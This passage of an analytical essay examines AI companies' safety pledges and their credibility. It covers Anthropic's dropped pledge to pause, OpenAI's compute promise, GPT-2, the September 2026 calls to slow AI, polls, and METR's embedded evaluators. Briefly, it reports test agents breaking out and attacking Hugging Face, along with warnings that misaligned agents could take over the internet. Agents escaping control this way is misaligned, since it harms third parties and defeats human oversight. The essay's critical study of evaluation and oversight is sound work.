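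### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, which he defends in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

Karnofsky's most important argument is that the pledge distorted Anthropic's assessment of its own models. If staff had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to pause or slow down on its own, at enormous cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

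A simple calculation shows how this could happen without anyone lying. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, m the harm avoided by declaring a dangerous model dangerous, and f the loss from declaring a harmless one dangerous. Declaring the model dangerous is worthwhile when

p × m > (1 − p) × f, or p > f / (f + m).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is 9. If declaring the model dangerous only requires extra filters, f might be 1, and the company should declare it dangerous when p is above 10%. If the declaration requires a long pause, f might be 21, and the company should wait until p is above 70%. Given the same evidence, a company that saw a 32% chance of danger would declare the model dangerous in the first case but not in the second.

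The higher bar may be sensible for deciding whether to pause, but it is a bad rule for telling the public how dangerous a model is. The old policy used one judgment for both purposes. Anthropic now describes the risk in a report and separately explains whether it thinks the benefits justify going ahead.

Karnofsky also argues that the highest requirements were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure them against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Anthropic makes a similar point, citing the research organization RAND, which judged that its highest security standard, level 5, was "currently not possible". RAND's judgment is weaker support than it appears, because GovAI identifies the standard that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations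 as level 4.

Karnofsky thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would have achieved little, because some competitors would have treated it as an opportunity. He also thinks it would not have alarmed governments much, because in the grey zone Anthropic could not have shown that the danger was high and might have looked like it was crying wolf. He adds that staff tend to follow the letter of an unreasonable rule rather than its purpose.

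He does credit the old policy with some successes. Anthropic made its models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons because the policy required it, and dozens of decisions across the company had to fit that aim. He concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner does better aiming for a personal record than a world record. He also saw colleagues hesitate to weaken a safeguard because they would have to explain the change in the next public report. This pressure is modest but useful, and it does not depend on a threat to pause.

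Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits. He fears that if people treat every change to a safety policy as a betrayal, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes and will keep policies that do not work. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version of its policy if he had expected people to treat it as unchangeable.

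### The price of breaking a promise

Mowshowitz and Habryka agree with much of this. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz thanks the company for saying openly that it would not keep its promises, which he thinks is much better than breaking them quietly just before a release. Both still think Anthropic should face consequences, because it benefited when people believed the pledge.

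Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, wrote in a question to Thomas that Anthropic and its staff had used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas conceded that the pledge had played some role in recruitment but disputed the last point, saying that the aim had been to turn such commitments into law by showing that they worked. Anthropic can point to California, New York and the European Union, which now require safety frameworks, but none of them requires a company to pause as the original pledge did.

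The critics also see a pattern, and several recall employees saying in earlier years that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. Ruben Bloom says he heard this in 2022 as a reason to worry less, and that the scaling policy later replaced it. Much of the evidence is private, so outsiders cannot establish how firm the earlier promise was. But Mowshowitz says Anthropic knew that many people believed in it and did not correct them.

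Thomas says that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like the new policy by January 2025, and to similar drafts for at least three months before its release. Outsiders could therefore have relied on the pledge for another year after people inside the company began to consider dropping it. A company cannot announce every idea under discussion, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before its publication. But Anthropic could have said publicly in 2025 that it was reconsidering the pledge to pause, so that anyone deciding whether to take a job there would have known.

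### Which points answer each other

Karnofsky mainly argues that the new policy is better than the old one, while his critics mainly argue that Anthropic misled people about how firm the old one was. Both can be right, and a good new policy does not compensate someone who relied on the old one.

The sides disagree more directly about whether people should object to revisions as such. Karnofsky thinks they should not, but Mowshowitz replies that people's anger enforced the pledge. No court could have made Anthropic pause, so the only penalty for breaking its word was damage to its reputation. If people judged every revision only on its merits, they would learn no more from a pledge than from a statement of current plans. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument here, though Karnofsky is right that reacting as harshly to good changes as to bad ones would discourage good ones.

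Anthropic could have avoided much of the conflict by saying prominently in 2023 that it would pause only if its main competitors did the same. People who relied on the pledge would then have known its limits. The pledge would also have attracted fewer recruits and less praise, and the critics say Anthropic gained those extra recruits and praise unfairly.

Karnofsky's argument about distorted risk assessments is stronger, and his critics leave it largely unanswered. Some later evidence supports it. Zinner reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. That threshold closely resembles one that, by Karnofsky's account, would have forced a pause under the old policy. Anthropic may have found the determination easier to make once it no longer had that consequence. But Anthropic made the determination in a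 prospectus, and a company that misleads investors risks lawsuits, so securities law may be the reason instead. Some disagreement about thresholds also remains, since METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Another way to reduce the pressure was to have outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic argued that no well-established organizations existed for this kind of review. GovAI replied that the company could have helped create such organizations by committing to work with them.

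GovAI's researchers reacted negatively to the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options for a company that cannot meet its own requirements. It could pause and fall behind, or it could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little to the risks from competitors' models. The third option, which they prefer, is to drop the pledge and explain why. The comparison is persuasive about what Anthropic should have done in 2026, but it does not excuse the promise Anthropic made in 2023.

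GovAI also challenges Anthropic's main justification, arguing that if safety depends on all companies acting together, Anthropic should campaign much harder for regulation than it seemed to be doing. GovAI suggests several pledges that Anthropic could have made alone with little downside, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its Roadmap goals or requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability.

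The change may have weakened other companies' promises too. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. GovAI hopes competitors will also adopt risk reports, but worries that they may scale back their commitments without becoming more transparent. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the new policy forces a company to write a good report, but he hopes readers will compare the reports and shame companies that write bad ones.

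### OpenAI's two promises

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. The pledge looks unusually precise for a safety pledge because it specified an amount, a purpose and a period. In May 2024 both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to its promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

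According to Fortune's sources, the team never learned whether it would get an equal share of the pledged computing power each year or most of it in the fourth. The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still provide the computing power to other safety researchers. But people who joined the team in 2023 needed it for their work then. Outsiders cannot check the total because OpenAI does not publish how it divides computing power among projects. If the company had promised a minimum amount each quarter and published what it provided, the team could have shown a shortfall within months.

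OpenAI's other promise was conditional. When it revised its safety framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

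The clause is more honest than an unconditional promise that OpenAI would abandon under pressure, because readers know in advance what could change the pledge. OpenAI could use it without breaking the pledge, as long as it did not lower its safeguards in silence. Critics can still fairly see the clause as permission to follow the least careful company. OpenAI itself would make the most important judgment, whether the change increases overall risk, while losing customers to a less careful competitor. The promise also becomes weaker if many companies have such a clause, because one reckless release could give all of them a reason to lower their standards.

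### Positions that cost something

A company gives stronger evidence of its intentions by keeping a position at a loss than by publishing a new promise. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest example. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused a demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

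Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for refusing, even though he doubts its pledges. He has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that says it will later, and Anthropic was already suffering consequences for its stand when it refused.

However, Anthropic was defending a narrower position than it had once held. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. When reporters asked Amodei about his company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. A company can thus keep a pledge even when doing so hurts it considerably, while the pledge covers less than many people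 assume.

It is less clear how much Anthropic's most recent act of restraint cost the company. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei revealed that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to work on security. Eadicicco reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Six weeks is a long time in a market where competitors release models every month or two. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to lose the company much money. One day's change in one company's share price is weak evidence, though, because investors may have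 been responding to something else Amodei announced.

Anthropic took this step nine months after withdrawing its pledge to pause, which had never led the company to pause while it was in force. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading company would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like this one. The delay doesn't clearly refute him, as it was short and Amodei presented it as a voluntary step towards the laws he wants. No one could have relied on it beforehand, either. Amodei writes in the same essay that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders can't tell when a company believes that.

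In April 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that he would say publicly that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly". He did not specify how long the pause would have to last or how much Anthropic would have to lose, so readers cannot tell whether six weeks is enough.

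## Danger warnings from companies that sell AI

The CDC, the British government and the EPA lost credibility mainly by understating a danger. A speaker can also lose credibility by overstating one, and people may then ignore the next warning. Holden Karnofsky worried about this when he wrote that Anthropic might have seemed to be crying wolf if it had paused without clear evidence of danger.

### Tornadoes and icy roads

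About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning no tornado appears in the warned area. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the share was higher, other things being equal. A rise of one standard deviation in the share increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

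Forecasters wouldn't necessarily save lives overall by warning less often. Simmons and Sutter estimated that if forecasters cut false alarms, they would also miss more tornadoes, and the deaths in those would roughly offset the lives saved.

Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Surveys asking people how they responded to warnings have produced conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, but Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found no such link. Their respondents also thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

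In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a much larger penalty if the roads froze. They received advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. Very high and very low rates of these false alarms both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

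A probability helps because a warning can be right to give even when the harm probably won't happen. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L, it is worth taking when the probability of harm is above

C / L.

Suppose salting the roads costs a town $1,000 and an untreated freeze costs it $10,000. The town should then salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 10%. On nights when the chance is just above that, about nine in ten recommendations to salt will be false alarms. A resident who hears only "salt the roads" will think the adviser is hopeless, but one who hears "there is a 10% chance of ice" can see that the advice is sound.

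Warnings about AI catastrophes can lose credibility even when they are accurate. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at above 10%. If the true chance is a little above 10%, this most likely won't have happened by 2036, and in that case many people will remember the warning as a false alarm.

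It will also be harder to tell whether precautions were necessary. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants learned the temperature each morning, so they knew whether an unsalted road would have frozen. If AI companies slow down and no catastrophe follows, nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. Residents find out within an hour or so whether a tornado warning was right, often several times a year in the same county, so they can learn how reliable the forecasters are. AI companies have issued few warnings specific enough for people to judge their reliability this way.

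### Speaking against one's interest

People also consider what a speaker gains from a warning. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had participants read an argument about the powers of courts and prosecutors, attributed either to a prosecutor or to a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, which would have been bad for him.

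Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) separated two reasons why listeners discount a speaker. A speaker may have a knowledge bias, because their background has given them a one-sided view of the facts, or a reporting bias, because they are unwilling to tell a particular audience what they know. In the experiment, students read a speech against a polluting company. Students who had expected the speaker to side with the company, because he had business ties or was addressing a pro-business audience, thought him less biased and found the speech more persuasive.

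Bayes' rule shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, then hears one of three speakers warn about it. The numbers are invented.

| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing at stake | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Gains by warning | 90% | 60% | 27% |
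| Loses by warning | 50% | 2% | 86% |

The speaker who gains from warning hardly changes the listener's mind, even if that speaker is sincere and the danger is real.

An AI company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its own interest, since most companies avoid frightening customers. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) argues that such warnings do hurt the company. By the 1930s, airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flying or even maintenance work, because these might make people think of a crash. In Gioino's view, when Amodei presents Anthropic as the safe AI company, he implies that the whole industry is unsafe.

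But a warning can also work as advertising. A model that could take over the internet must be very capable, and investors and business customers pay for capability. Admitting a danger can also make a seller seem honest. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, tested advertisements for products such as cigarettes, with and without a health warning. The warning put people off when they expected to get the product soon. When time passed between the advertisement and the purchase, or delivery was months away, the warning made people more willing to buy, apparently because they trusted the advertiser more. AI companies mostly warn about future models, while customers are buying today's, so they may lose few sales by warning.

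Whether a warning goes against a company's interest depends on what the company proposes to do about the danger. A company loses money if it withdraws its current product as unsafe, but it may lose nothing by warning that future AI will be dangerous and calling on the government to regulate everyone. It may even gain if it can meet the new rules more easily than its competitors.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, on 14 February 2019. It released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam and abuse automatically. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, co-wrote the technical paper.

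When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, it called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. News outlets reduced this to headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release".

Many researchers scorned the warning. Anima Anandkumar, who led AI research at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from checking its results. Others suspected a publicity stunt. The timing later gave them an argument, because OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it in July. But nothing shows that the warning helped bring in that money.

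OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, writing that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also cited a survey by researchers at Cornell University. Readers had rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so the extra danger from releasing the full model looked small.

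OpenAI's warning was a false alarm by the standard of the tornado studies, since the harm did not follow, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI judged the risk badly. It said that people *could* misuse the model and gave no probability, so the outcome cannot show whether it was overconfident. It released the model in stages so that it could look for misuse before going further, and it released the full model after finding little. The kinds of misuse it described occurred with later models. In 2024, OpenAI reported shutting down covert propaganda campaigns that had used its systems.

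GPT-2 nevertheless became a standard example for people who doubt warnings from AI companies. Most of them remember the headline, much as many Australians remembered that the Reserve Bank expected to hold interest rates until 2024 but forgot the conditions it attached. OpenAI might have protected itself better by giving a probability, such as a 10% chance of finding serious misuse within six months, and by saying in February 2019 what evidence would lead it to release the full model.

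### Nine hours in September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 were much graver. That summer, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for the ability to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi). In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI threatened humanity.

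On Saturday, 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published at 10 a.m. in New York. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed at 7 p.m., saying the details needed work but the direction was correct.

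Axios described this as four companies endorsing a potential pause, which is stronger than what Amodei had proposed. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman also said progress would remain rapid, though slower than it could have been. If the companies keep training models, a reader who saw only the word "pause" may wrongly conclude they have broken a promise.

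Amodei also worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents "could be capable" of taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike most such warnings, this forecast has a date, March to September 2027. But it only concerns what agents could do, so it would not be refuted if no such attack happens in 2027, though critics would probably still count it as a false alarm.

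### The suspicions

Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported within three days that distrust of the companies had ended any hope of quick action. Much of the distrust concerned money. Anthropic was about to file for a share sale that many expected to raise $100 billion and value the company at $2 trillion. It was telling the public that its product might destroy humanity while telling investors about the profits.

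Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The price was above the range Anthropic had set, but the valuation was well below the $2 trillion some had expected, so the sale doesn't show whether the warning attracted investors or put them off. Nearly 98% of the shares came from the company, and existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of stock. That makes a plan to frighten the public and cash out seem unlikely, although everyone who kept shares still gained from a high price.

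Critics also suspected AI companies of trying to protect their market position. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Sacks calls this a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Businesses that use cheap, downloadable models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, feared that new rules would restrict those models too.

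This suspicion fits some of the facts. The four companies that agreed were all near the front of the field, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. But the same pattern would appear if the warnings came from honest fear, because people running the leading companies see the most advanced models first.

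Olson also reported doubts about the people who would check the companies. Many safety organizations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, accept free use of their models, or take money from funders concerned with human extinction. Critics made this complaint about METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator. Confirmation adds less credibility to a warning than it seems to when it comes from the same small circle as the warning itself.

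Several critics accepted that Amodei was sincere. The investor Gavin Baker said Amodei surely was, but that the proposals would benefit Amodei's business in the long run. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf adds that people will read the essay as responsible leadership if they see Amodei as the good man of AI, and as more salesmanship if they see him as a huckster. Americans had split in a similar way over why the CDC changed its advice.

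These critics suspect what Eagly and colleagues call knowledge bias more than lying. A person who has worked on AI for twelve years, among colleagues who fear it, may sincerely overestimate the danger. He may also sincerely believe that the remedy is rules his company can easily meet. Critics could be convinced of his honesty and still have both doubts.

### What the companies said and gave up

Amodei gave two reasons for speaking when he did. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from studying them for longer. He argued that spending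 another year or two studying today's models would be worthwhile.

OpenAI had published its own proposals days before Amodei's essay. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that OpenAI would support international rules on when development should slow or stop, even if they held back its own models. Altman said that pacing development had significant drawbacks but was worth it.

Amodei expected to be accused of self-interest and wrote that Anthropic's earlier warnings had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. He also argued that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a good reason to adopt the policy, but it doesn't help his credibility, because by his own account the policy he most wanted would cost Anthropic little.

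Admitting such a benefit may still be wise. Forehand and Grier (2003), in *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, found that people thought worst of a company when it obviously stood to gain but claimed to be acting purely for the public, and that this pretence did more harm than the gain itself. An AI company could write that it expects the rules it proposes to favor it over smaller competitors, and explain why it thinks the public would benefit anyway.

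Steps a company takes alone are better evidence that its warnings are sincere. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies did the same. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Putting off a public offering is a clearer example of acting against one's own interest than publishing an essay, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait. Neither chief executive gave up a job to deliver a warning, as Coxon did.

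That weekend, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic later delayed training its next model, which partly meets his challenge. Nolan reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

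However, Amodei asked less of his own company than he wanted the law to require. He proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic would try waiting 14 days on its own. The shorter period is defensible because a company that waits alone loses ground to competitors, but it also shows roughly how much Anthropic was willing to give up if others did not do the same.

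### What the polls measure

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes the most direct recent question about trust. In the national poll of American adults, released on 30 September, 3% said they had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% said some, 29% said not so much, and 45% said none at all. The question was about trust in these leaders generally, so the results don't show whether people believe what the leaders say about risk.

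The same poll suggests that many people believe the warnings without trusting the source. It found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders. At least 47% must therefore hold both views. Their fears may come from films, the news or their own use of AI, so the overlap doesn't prove that the companies convinced them.

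Other polls found support for slowing AI down. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported in October that 64% of people in an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly three in four people said technology companies were not doing enough to prevent harm, and more than half thought slowing AI would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). These polls are also only indirect evidence about credibility, because someone can think that companies do too little and still think they are honest about it.

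Small differences in wording can change poll results. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. When Gallup (2026) asked about society and included the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose that option and 39% said more harm. A company or critic could cite whichever figure suits their argument.

### Distrust before and after a reversal

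Low public trust in a company that has withdrawn a safety statement may have nothing to do with the withdrawal. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel, with slightly different wording in the first survey.

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
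| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, before Anthropic published its pledge to pause. In the year that included the pledge's withdrawal, concern rose by only two points, which could be chance.

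These figures measure concern, not trust, but they make it unlikely that broken pledges caused the public's unease about AI. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched two weeks before the December 2022 survey, is a more obvious explanation. The companies' warnings may also have contributed. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Gioino, Amodei denied in August 2026 that chief executives' warnings had caused the negative view of AI and blamed the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it had promised. The Pew figures cannot show whether the warnings contributed, because ChatGPT and the warnings reached the public in the same few months.

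Gallup's figures are less steady. The share of people who said AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell in 2026. Anthropic withdrew its pledge and corrected its risk rating that year, but the trust question covers every business that uses AI, and most respondents had probably never heard of either event.

Distrust after a reversal is easiest to find among specialists, such as those who criticized Anthropic for dropping its pledge to pause. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its share sale, some because they thought it had pushed the industry towards AI that improves itself. Days before the sale, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These critics had once been among Anthropic's closest allies,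 so they had more trust to lose than the average adult.

A pollster could measure how a reversal affects public trust by questioning the same people before and after it and asking whether they had heard about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust falls from 30% to 22% among those who had heard and from 30% to 27% among those who had not. The reversal would account for about 5 points of the 8-point drop among those who had heard, and other events would account for the remaining 3. This estimate would be rough, because people who follow AI news differ from those who don't, but it would separate a response to the reversal from a general dislike of AI companies.

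Most adults were highly confident in the CDC when the pandemic began, so surveys could record the loss of confidence that followed. Only 24% trust AI leaders, and most of them trust weakly, so if a company reversed itself and lost nearly all its credibility with the people who read its reports, a national poll might barely show the change.

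## Outside checks and legal penalties

A company that few people trust can still make a believable statement if somebody else can catch it lying and penalize it. The risk of a penalty gives a company with something to hide a reason not to make the same statement.

To expose a false statement, an outside evaluator has to see the relevant evidence, be willing to report a bad result, and be free to publish it. If the chance of each is 80% (the numbers here are invented), the evaluator exposes a false statement about 51% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51. Call this probability c. If a false reassurance gains the company g and exposure would cost it L, lying is a bad bet when

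c × L > g.

If the company gains 10 by lying and loses 30 if exposed, the expected loss is about 15, so it does better by being honest. If it removes most of the evidence from the published report, the chance of effective publication falls to 30%, the probability of exposure to about 19%, and the expected loss to just under 6. The company then does better by lying again, although the evaluator sees as much as before. It also does better by lying if exposure has no consequence, because L, the loss from exposure, is then close to zero.

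The formula covers only deliberate lies. No threat of a penalty could have deterred Anthropic's mistaken rating for biological weapons, because the company had not noticed the error. But an outsider with access might have found the missing filters, so outside checks can be useful even when everyone is honest.

### METR inside Anthropic

For most of its reviews, METR has read what a company chose to show it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the 11 February text and then a revision received on 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. In May, METR again published both an original and an updated review, of the section on automated research in the February risk report. A company may therefore revise its wording during a review without anyone threatening a penalty.

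METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that it had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations.

Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see this material and share evidence and conclusions with the public.

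The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR disclosed the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

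Readers can learn a lot from such a report if they trust METR, but it gives them little to examine for themselves. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an assessment whose main evidence is secret.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused, saying the information could help other developers go faster. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish commercial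 secrets does not justify withholding them from a committee that will keep them private. The distinction is fair, although every extra reader makes a leak more likely.

Access to the private version of Anthropic's August report did reveal details that outsiders could not have found. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

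The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out its doubt. The omission mattered in November, when the company told investors it had met its threshold of a doubling. That news would have surprised readers of the private version much less.

### Whether METR is independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

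METR's published policies address financial conflicts of interest better than those arising from personal relationships. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute. It does use significant free access to the companies' models, and it promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. Readers who know about a conflict can discount a favorable report, but they cannot tell how much to discount it.

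The objection about staff is partly about scale. METR lists 27 technical staff for all its work, so the six at Anthropic are already a large share. If every leading company admitted a team of that size, METR would have to grow to supply them all.

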